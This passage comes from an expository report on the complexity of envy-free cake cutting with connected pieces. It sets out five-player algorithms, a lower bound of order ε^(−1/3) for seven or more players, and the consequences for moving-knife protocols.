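With four players, three prepared pieces would have to be split between the two sides of the anchor, for instance two on the left and one on the right. When the anchor is close to 1, the piece on the right is too small for anyone to want. Robustness then requires the two pieces on the left to be small as well, although most of the cake is on that side. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues therefore allow an unused interval on the left too.

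The same idea works for five players. For a given anchor m, the four prepared pieces are

P₁ = [0, ℓ₁], P₂ = [m−ℓ₂, m], P₃ = [m, m+ℓ₃] and P₄ = [1−ℓ₄, 1].

One spare interval lies between P₁ and P₂ and the other between P₃ and P₄. The pieces must be robust and as large as possible, meaning that at least one spare interval is empty. For hungry players, exactly one choice of the four lengths meets these requirements, and it changes continuously with m.

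The function h(m) compares the right-hand spare interval with the other pieces. At m = 0 this interval is the whole cake and everyone prefers it, while at m = 1 it is empty and everyone prefers another piece. At some position in between, a player finds it as good as any other piece and nobody strictly prefers it. A hungry player would not choose an empty interval, so the right-hand interval isn't empty and the left-hand one must be empty. The five remaining pieces then make up the whole cake. The indifferent player takes the right-hand interval, and the other four players each take one of the prepared pieces.

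The table shows this for Alice, Bob, Carol, Erin and Frank, whose density is 3x². The left-hand spare interval is empty in every row.

| Anchor | Lengths of P₁, P₂, P₃ and P₄ | Right-hand spare interval | Who prefers the spare interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 0.137, 0.163, 0.163, 0.064 | 0.473 | Alice, Bob, Carol, Frank |
| 0.400 | 0.175, 0.225, 0.225, 0.123 | 0.253 | Alice, Bob, Frank |
| 0.431 | 0.187, 0.245, 0.245, 0.146 | 0.177 | nobody, but Bob is indifferent |
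| 0.450 | 0.193, 0.257, 0.257, 0.162 | 0.131 | nobody |
| 0.500 | 0.209, 0.291, 0.291, 0.209 | 0 | nobody |

In all these rows, Erin wants P₁ and Frank wants P₄. Carol is indifferent between P₁ and P₂, Alice between P₂ and P₃, and Bob between P₃ and P₄. If Erin leaves, the others take the four pieces in the order Carol, Alice, Bob, Frank. If Alice leaves, the order is Erin, Carol, Bob, Frank. At the anchor position 0.431, Bob leaves with the spare interval, which he values at 0.271, and Erin, Carol, Alice and Frank take P₁ to P₄ in that order.

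### Why the four lengths exist

To find the lengths for a fixed anchor, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues let each player distribute a weight of 1 over the four prepared pieces. Almost all of this weight goes to the player's favourite piece, or is split nearly equally if there are several favourites, and the weights change continuously with the lengths. The five players' weights add up to 5, so the researchers look for lengths that give each piece a total weight of 5/4.

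Such lengths make the pieces robust, up to a small error. Any k of the pieces have a total weight of 5k/4. Each player contributes at most 1, so if one player leaves, the remaining weight is more than k−1, and at least k of the remaining players have a favourite among the k pieces. Small amounts of weight on pieces that are not favourites do not change this count. Since this holds for every group of pieces, by Hall's theorem each piece can go to a different remaining player who likes it.

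Repeated use of the intermediate value theorem gives the lengths. With the first three lengths fixed, P₄ grows until its weight is 5/4. Next, P₃ grows, while P₄ keeps adjusting, until P₃ also has weight 5/4. P₂ then grows in the same way. The weights add up to 5, so P₁ must also have weight 5/4. Then ℓ₁ increases from zero, and the other lengths increase with it, until the pieces fill one side of the anchor. Taking the limit as the error shrinks to zero gives exactly robust pieces.

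No second choice of lengths can work. If one did, exactly k pieces would be longer in the second choice than in the first, for some k between 1 and 3, exchanging the two choices if necessary. In the first choice, at least k+1 players have a favourite among these k pieces, because otherwise fewer than k players would be left to take them after one of those players left. In the second choice, these players strictly prefer the same group, because its pieces have grown and the others have not. At most 4−k players remain for the other 4−k pieces, so if one of them leaves, a piece has no taker.

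Following the existence proof directly would require a search with five nested bisections. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues reduce this to three by guessing which players are indifferent between which pieces. Each guess is a tree connecting the five players to the four pieces, and the number of such trees is fixed at 32,000. Given the right tree and a trial value for ℓ₁, the players can mark the other pieces one after another. In the example, Carol marks P₂, Alice marks P₃ and Bob marks P₄. If the pieces don't fit, ℓ₁ was too large.

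This takes O(log²(1/ε)) Eval queries for one position of the anchor and O(log³(1/ε)) for the complete search. The valuations must be monotone and have a limit on how fast they change, but they don't have to be additive.

### A two-dimensional family with readable rows

*Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected ε-Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, by Mackenzie and Suzuki, independently solves the five-player problem. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude developed the proofs and wrote most of the paper under Mackenzie and Suzuki's direction. The proof-checking language Lean has verified the paper's query bounds for four and five players. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues obtained their algorithm by working with OpenAI's ChatGPT 6 Astra, then simplified it and wrote their paper themselves.

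Their search reserves two of the five pieces, the second and third, and leaves the other three open. Let the cuts be x ≤ c ≤ b ≤ d. For given outer pieces, each player notes the value of their favourite open piece and makes two marks:

- the point where the second piece, growing to the right from x, reaches that value;
- the point where the third piece, growing to the left from b, reaches it.

The cuts must make c both the second smallest of the first marks and the second largest of the second marks. At least two players then find the second piece as good as any open piece, and at most one finds it strictly better. The same is true of the third piece. Two different players can therefore each take a reserved piece as a favourite, and each of the other three has a favourite among the open pieces. The division is envy-free if these three can each take a different favourite.

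The rule determines b and c from x and d, so the divisions form a two-dimensional family. A row is the set of divisions with a given d. The table shows three divisions from the row with d = 0.854, for the same five players.

| Cuts x, c and b | Second piece | Third piece | What the other three want |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100, 0.254, 0.476 | Erin | Carol | Alice, Bob and Frank want the fourth piece |
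| 0.187, 0.431, 0.676 | Carol | Alice | Erin wants the first, Bob the fourth and Frank the last |
| 0.250, 0.578, 0.828 | Alice | Bob | Carol and Erin want the first piece, Frank the last |

The middle row of the table is the envy-free division that the anchor method found.

A search over the whole family needs a test for which half to keep. For each division, Mackenzie and Suzuki count how many of the three remaining players want each open piece and subtract the target of one. The three differences add up to zero, so they define a vector in a plane. On each edge of the family, at least one open piece is empty and no player wants it, which forces the vector to make one complete turn as the division moves around the boundary. The search can therefore keep a half whose boundary has a nonzero winding number.

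For a general function, following the arrow along a dividing line takes on the order of 1/ε readings, but the rows here have extra structure. When x moves right and d stays fixed, b also moves right, so the first piece grows, the fourth shrinks and the last stays the same. Each player's preference between any two open pieces can therefore switch only once along the row. With five players and three pairs of pieces, a row has at most 15 switching points.

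Between neighbouring switching points, every player's favourite open piece stays the same, though the owners of the reserved pieces may change, and the arrow may jump each time they do. With five players and three open pieces, some open piece is the favourite of at most one player, so at most one of the three remaining players can want it anywhere along this stretch. After a small adjustment to the targets, the arrow therefore stays strictly on one side of a line and cannot make a complete turn. The search only needs to check the arrow at the switching points and at the ends of the stretches, which is at most 47 divisions per row.

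For additive valuations, the search can find all the switching points and readings on a row with O(log(1/ε)) queries. It examines O(log(1/ε)) rows, so it uses O(log²(1/ε)) queries in total. Once the search has narrowed to a strip one row high, it repeatedly halves the strip's width until a single small cell remains. The assignments at the cell's four corners can be combined into one that is nearly envy-free. For monotone valuations, the method takes O(log³(1/ε)) Eval queries when the limit on how fast values change is fixed, the same bound as for the anchor method.

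The argument depends in two ways on having five players. Reserving two of the five pieces leaves three open, so the arrow lies in a plane. With six players, reserving two pieces would leave four open and require a three-dimensional search. Reserving three would keep the search in a plane, but six players could then spread their favourites evenly, two for each open piece, and the argument about the stretches would fail.

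### Eight searches in a row for four players

For four players, Mackenzie and Suzuki reserve the two middle pieces for two players who each take one as a favourite, and leave the two end pieces open. The possible divisions now form a curve instead of a surface. A division on this curve fails to be envy-free only if the other two players strictly prefer the same end piece. Along the curve, both outer cuts move to the right, so each player switches once from preferring the right-hand end piece to preferring the left-hand one.

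Four bisections find these switching points, and the players then test the divisions at the second and third. In the example, Erin switches first, then Carol, Alice and Bob. At Alice's switch, the cuts are at 0.209, 0.5 and 0.791. This division is envy-free if the pieces go to Erin, Carol, Alice and Bob from left to right. Carol is indifferent between the first two pieces, and Bob between the last two.

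If neither test succeeds, the remaining players compete for the right-hand end piece at the second switch and for the left-hand one at the third. Mackenzie and Suzuki avoid bisecting along the curve, which would take many steps because finding each point on it already takes a search. Instead, they split the players into two pairs, the two who switch first and the two who switch last. For the first pair, they calculate a boundary between the divisions where some middle cut makes the left-hand end piece a favourite of both players and the divisions where no middle cut does. They calculate a corresponding boundary for the second pair and the right-hand end piece.

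Two more bisections find the relevant stretch of the first boundary, and another finds a point where the boundaries cross. This point fixes the outer cuts x and b. Either a few comparisons now give an envy-free division with these outer cuts, or the division on the original curve with the same b is envy-free. In the second case, an eighth bisection finds the division.

Each bisection varies a single number in a fixed formula, and later bisections use the earlier results as constants. The total is therefore O(log(1/ε)) queries, which matches Brânzei and Nisan's lower bound up to a constant factor. Eight consecutive searches of 20 rounds each take 160 rounds, whereas nesting two such searches takes 400 and nesting three takes 8,000.

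### Which searches are moving-knife protocols

The four-player method appears to fit Brânzei and Nisan's definition of a moving-knife protocol. In each of the eight searches, the first cut can serve as the clock. Individual players place the other marks with a few queries, and the referee computes the remaining positions as minima, maxima or second-largest values. If the densities lie between two positive constants, all these positions are Lipschitz continuous. Replacing each bisection with a moving-knife step gives an exactly envy-free division with three cuts in at most eight steps. This would answer Barbanel and Brams's question, although Mackenzie and Suzuki don't describe their method as a moving-knife protocol.

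The definition also requires small errors in the steps to cause only small envy in the result. Mackenzie and Suzuki avoid this issue by solving every search exactly on simplified valuations. A near-tie between the second and third switching points could put players in the wrong pairs, but the division at the second switch would still be nearly envy-free, because the player with the third switch is almost indifferent between the end pieces there. Nobody appears to have published a check of this requirement for all eight steps.

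Both five-player methods nest searches, so neither fits the definition as it stands. For some players, the anchor method does not need its inner search. In the five-player example, ℓ₁ can be the clock. Carol places the next cut to make the first two pieces equal in her view, Alice places the third cut to make the second and third pieces equal in hers, and Bob places the last cut to make P₃ and P₄ equal in his. The trigger is the largest preference for the spare interval, and one moving-knife step finds the division.

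That step works because the same players remain indifferent between the same pieces as the knives move. In general, these ties can change during the movement, and then different players must place the cuts. For three players, the middle mark gives the right cut for every pattern of ties. Neither November paper gives such a fixed formula for five players.

Mackenzie and Suzuki's five-player search departs further from the moving-knife definition. It picks one of two halves by computing a winding number from a whole row, whereas a moving-knife step uses the sign of a trigger at one moment. The number of rows it examines also grows as ε shrinks.

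It is therefore not known whether five players have a moving-knife protocol with a constant number of steps. By the simulation theorem, such a protocol would reduce the upper bound for five players with bounded densities from O(log²(1/ε)) to O(log(1/ε)) queries. The known lower bound of Ω(log(1/ε)) does not rule out such a protocol, but a proof that these players need more than O(log(1/ε)) queries would.

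## Seven or more players: a lower bound that excludes moving knives

Up to five players can reach an approximately envy-free division into single pieces with a number of queries that grows only like a power of log(1/ε). With seven or more players, this is no longer possible. *Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected ε-Envy-Free Cake Cutting* proves that for every fixed number n ≥ 7 of additive players, there is a positive constant c_n such that any deterministic protocol needs at least

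c_n · ε^(−1/3)

queries on some valuations once ε is small enough. A randomized protocol that succeeds at least two thirds of the time needs the same order of queries on average. Exhaustive search takes O(1/ε) queries, so the true exponent lies somewhere between 1/3 and 1.

The proof starts from a search problem that no method can solve quickly. It represents this problem as two curves and encodes them in the valuations of seven players. Every approximately envy-free division then reveals the solution, but each query reveals only a little about it. Lean has verified the proof for deterministic protocols.

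### A path without shortcuts

The search takes place in N layers, each with N numbered vertices. A hidden path passes through one vertex in each layer, starting at vertex 1 of the first layer. A seeker may probe any vertex. If the vertex is on the path, the seeker learns which vertices come before and after it. Otherwise the seeker learns only that it is not on the path. The seeker must find the path's last vertex.

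Following the path from the start takes N − 1 probes, because each probe reveals the next vertex. No deterministic method is faster in the worst case. If the seeker probes ahead, a hider can answer that the vertex is not on the path. When the seeker probes the last vertex revealed, the hider continues the path to a vertex the seeker has not probed. After N − 2 probes, the last layer still contains at least two possible ends. If the path is random, guessing helps little. With a thousand layers, a hundred probes and a final guess succeed at most 11% of the time.

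### Two curves that must cross

In 2016 Aviv Adler, Constantinos Daskalakis and Erik Demaine introduced the crossing-curves problem. A red curve joins the bottom-left corner of a square to the top-right, and a blue curve joins the top-left to the bottom-right. The curves must cross, and the task is to find a time on each curve such that the two times give the same point. Adler and colleagues proved that the problem belongs to PPAD and asked how hard it is. Hollender and colleagues gave the first lower bounds in June 2026.

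The problem is easy for monotone curves, which cross a grid with D points per side in about 2D steps, but it becomes hard if the curves are allowed D^c extra steps, for any constant c > 0.

Mackenzie and Suzuki adapt the routing that Hollender and colleagues use. Their grid is 3N² steps wide, with three consecutive steps for each vertex, arranged layer by layer. By default, the red curve follows a horizontal line and the blue curve another just below it. The red curve is used for the odd layers and the blue curve for the even ones.

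When a curve reaches one of its own vertices on the path, it leaves a gap in its line and detours across the other curve's line, through the gaps at the previous and next vertices of the path. The last vertex has no successor, so that vertex's curve stays on its line there and leaves no gap. The detour from the vertex before it runs into that line, the only place where the curves meet.

The table gives an example with three layers of three vertices and a path through vertices 1, 2 and 3. It lists the corners of each route on the 27-by-27 grid.

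| Curve | Route |
|---|---|
| Red | (0,0), (13,0), (13,14), (3,14), (3,15), (27,15), (27,27) |
| Blue | (0,27), (0,12), (12,12), (12,13), (2,13), (2,16), (25,16), (25,13), (15,13), (15,12), (27,12), (27,0) |

The red curve passes through a gap in the blue curve at column 13, and the blue curve passes through a gap in the red curve at column 2. Column 25 has no gap, so the curves meet at (25,15). If the path ended at vertex 1 or 2 of the last layer, they would meet in column 19 or 22 instead, so the end of the path can be read from where they cross.

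### From three players to seven

Hollender and colleagues' hard cake for three identical players already encodes two such curves, but it requires valuations in which extra cake can make a piece worse. Moving the first cut must change the values of the first two pieces in two independent ways, one for each coordinate of the red curve. An additive valuation can't do this, because the first piece gains exactly the value that the second loses. Mackenzie and Suzuki spread the two coordinates over several players with different valuations.

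Mackenzie and Suzuki's cake has seven slots of equal length, and the six cuts must fall near the borders between them. Each player places a large extra value on the centres of two slots. The pairs form a ring through slots 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 2, 6 and back to 1, so each player's second slot is the next player's first. If one player takes their second slot, the next player must also take their second, and so on round the ring. So either everyone gets their first slot or everyone gets their second. The idea of ordering the comparisons differently from the slots on the cake comes from Kawase and colleagues.

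Under these valuations, each slot has what Mackenzie and Suzuki call a price, a number that depends only on the cuts. The difference between a player's values for their two slots equals the difference between the slots' prices. If everyone has their first slot, each price is at least as high as the next one in the ring, up to a small error. These inequalities lead round the ring and back to the first price, so all seven prices must be almost equal. If everyone has their second slot, the inequalities are reversed and the conclusion is the same.

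Near the second and fifth borders, the valuations contain small adjustments taken from the red and blue curves. Let s and t be the distances of the second and fifth cuts from these borders, measured to the right in a suitable unit. Let S and T be the same numbers restricted to the range from 0 to 1, so that they can serve as times on the curves. Almost equal prices force

s − S ≈ g·(B₁(T) − R₁(S)) and t − T ≈ g·(B₂(T) − R₂(S)),

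where R and B are the positions of the red and blue curves, the subscripts stand for the horizontal and vertical coordinates, and g is a small scaling factor. The error is proportional to ε.

If s and t both lie between 0 and 1, the left-hand sides are zero, so the curves nearly meet at times S and T. Cuts outside this range do not create false solutions. If s is negative, for instance, then S = 0 and the red curve is at its starting corner. There, B₁(T) − R₁(S) cannot be negative, but s − S is. The two sides can agree only if both are close to zero, so the horizontal coordinates are again close.

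Adding an arbitrary eighth player might make the division easier, so for larger groups Mackenzie and Suzuki split one slot, away from the two special borders, into several smaller links of the same ring. The rest of the argument is unchanged.

### What one answer reveals

An exact answer to a query is a real number, which could in principle reveal the whole path. The construction prevents this by giving each vertex its own block of time on the curve. One probe of a vertex is enough to determine the curve throughout that block. The value of [0,y] depends on at most one curve at one time, so computing it takes at most one probe. An Eval query has two endpoints, so it takes at most two probes.

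Cut queries are harder to answer because the relevant time depends on the answer. Mackenzie and Suzuki first calculate where the mark would be if the curve made none of its later detours. The detours change the values so little that the true mark must lie in a short stretch of cake around this point. The stretch covers less time than one block, so it overlaps at most two blocks. Two probes are enough to determine the curve there, and a third gives the value at the starting point of the query. A protocol that makes Q queries therefore finds the end of the path with about 3Q probes, so Q must be at least of order N.

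The exponent 1/3 comes from the length of the curves. There are N² vertices, each with a block of time proportional to N, so a curve takes on the order of N³ steps to cross a grid of width 3N². When time and space are both rescaled to 1, its speed can be of order N. The construction must shrink the curves by a factor of the same order to keep all densities positive. Neighbouring grid lines are about 1/N² apart, so after shrinking, the differences that matter are of order 1/N³. With an error ε of this size, the path can have about ε^(−1/3) layers.

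### UEOPL and the cost of computation

The query bound does not apply to an algorithm that receives the valuations as short programs and can analyse them. For that setting, Mackenzie and Suzuki use UEOPL (Unique End of Potential Line), a subclass of PPAD. The network in PPAD's central problem may contain many lines, but in UEOPL it is meant to contain only one, and each vertex on that line has a number, its potential, that increases along the line. The task is to find the end of the line or show that the network violates these conditions.

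The hidden path is a small example in which the layer number is the potential. A searcher can tell from a vertex's layer how far along the path it would be, but not which vertex in the middle layer is on the path. So the potential doesn't allow bisection, and the line may have exponentially many vertices.

UEOPL contains problems for which researchers have sought fast algorithms for decades without success. One is solving simple stochastic games, in which two opponents move a token around a network and chance decides some of the moves. Some cryptographic assumptions also imply that UEOPL contains problems without polynomial-time algorithms.

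| Players | Queries for additive players | Running time when programs give the valuations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | a power of log(1/ε) | polynomial |
| 6 | at least Ω(log(1/ε)), at most O(1/ε) | open |
| 7 to 12 | at least Ω(ε^(−1/3)), at most O(1/ε) | UEOPL-hard |
| 13 or more | at least Ω(ε^(−1/3)), at most O(1/ε) | PPAD-complete |

A UEOPL-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in UEOPL. The result for seven players follows from the same encoding of curves. For thirteen players, Mackenzie and Suzuki encode a two-dimensional Brouwer problem instead. Two cuts represent a point of the square, and other cuts represent the arrows at three nearby places, at least two of which are reliable. The envy comparisons then ensure that a step along the arrows hardly moves the point.

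### Why no moving-knife protocol exists

Suppose a robust moving-knife protocol with a constant number of steps always produced an exactly envy-free division among seven players, with a single piece for each player. Four observations lead to a contradiction.

1. By the simulation theorem, O(log(1/ε)) queries would be enough for an ε-envy-free division with at most six cuts, provided all densities lie between two fixed positive constants. Every player needs almost 1/7 of the cake, so each would receive exactly one of the seven pieces.
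2. The hard valuations meet this condition. For seven players, their densities lie between about 1/3 and 1.3 million. The range is wide, but it does not change as ε shrinks.
3. For these valuations, every protocol needs at least c₇·ε^(−1/3) queries in the worst case. This holds even if the protocol may evaluate and cut at any point, so it also covers the restricted queries of the simulation.
4. For small enough ε, c₇·ε^(−1/3) is larger than any fixed multiple of log(1/ε).

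So no such protocol exists, and the same argument works for every larger number of players. The argument needs a single Lipschitz constant that holds for all valuations within the density bounds, because the hard valuations change with ε. Brânzei and Nisan treat this constant as fixed in their proof. For a knife placed by Cut queries, the constant depends only on those bounds.

Brânzei and Nisan had already used this reasoning when they noted that their conjectured lower bound of Ω(1/ε) would rule out moving-knife protocols. Their conjecture proved false for four players, but the weaker bound of ε^(−1/3) is enough to rule them out for seven. Mackenzie and Suzuki present their theorem as a result about queries and do not draw this conclusion in their introduction or alongside the theorem.

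The next table compares the growth rates without their constants.

| | ε = 10⁻⁶ | ε = 10⁻³⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| log₂(1/ε), for a moving-knife protocol | 20 | 100 |
| ε^(−1/3), for the lower bound | 100 | 10,000,000,000 |

The constants in the proof are large. For seven players, even a path with three layers requires ε below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so the proof gives no useful bound when ε is one in a million. When ε is 10⁻³⁰, the proof allows about 49,000 layers, which gives a lower bound of roughly 16,000 queries instead of ten billion. The theorem excludes a moving-knife protocol because of how the two quantities grow, but it does not show that a division accurate to a millionth requires many queries.

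### What the exclusion does not cover

The six-player case remains open, although the AI systems that developed the other proofs also worked on it. A proof that six players need more than O(log(1/ε)) queries would rule out a moving-knife protocol by the same argument, if the proof used densities with fixed positive bounds.

The exclusion applies only to protocols that fit Brânzei and Nisan's definition and have a constant number of steps. It also covers only divisions that allocate the whole cake and give each player a single piece. Ye and Bai note that if some cake may remain unallocated, bounded protocols can give every player a single piece of positive value without envy.

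Some families of valuations are also much easier than the worst case. Siddharth Barman and Nidhi Rathi found an efficient method for players who can be ordered so that, for any two of them, the later player's density divided by the earlier player's never decreases from left to right. The players in this report's examples can be ordered this way, as Erin, Carol, Alice, Bob and Frank. However, Barman and Rathi also require positive densities, and some of these players' densities fall to zero at an end of the cake.

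### Messages instead of queries

Players who can send arbitrary messages may need far fewer bits than one would expect from the query bound. In Mackenzie and Suzuki's construction, one of the seven valuations contains adjustments from both curves. If everyone knows that the valuations come from this construction, the player with that valuation can trace the curves, find the end of the path and announce a suitable division in O(log(1/ε)) bits. Proving a lower bound on communication would require different valuations, in which no single player has so much of the information.

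The query bound does not exclude protocols in the larger class of moving-knife protocols that Brânzei and Nisan defined for communication, in which players may use their whole valuations to place a knife. In the seven-player construction, the player who knows both curves could put the knives in the right places.

Hollender and Rubinstein's lower bound for four players with non-monotone valuations grows like a power of 1/ε and does apply to communication. The June 2026 construction for three players cannot give a communication lower bound because its players are identical.

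For five additive players with bounded densities, the O(log²(1/ε)) queries translate into O(log³(1/ε)) bits of messages. For seven or more, the only known general method is to send complete rounded valuations, which takes O((1/ε)·log(1/ε)) bits. The known lower bound is only Ω(log(1/ε)), which already holds for proportional division, and no published result appears to narrow this gap.
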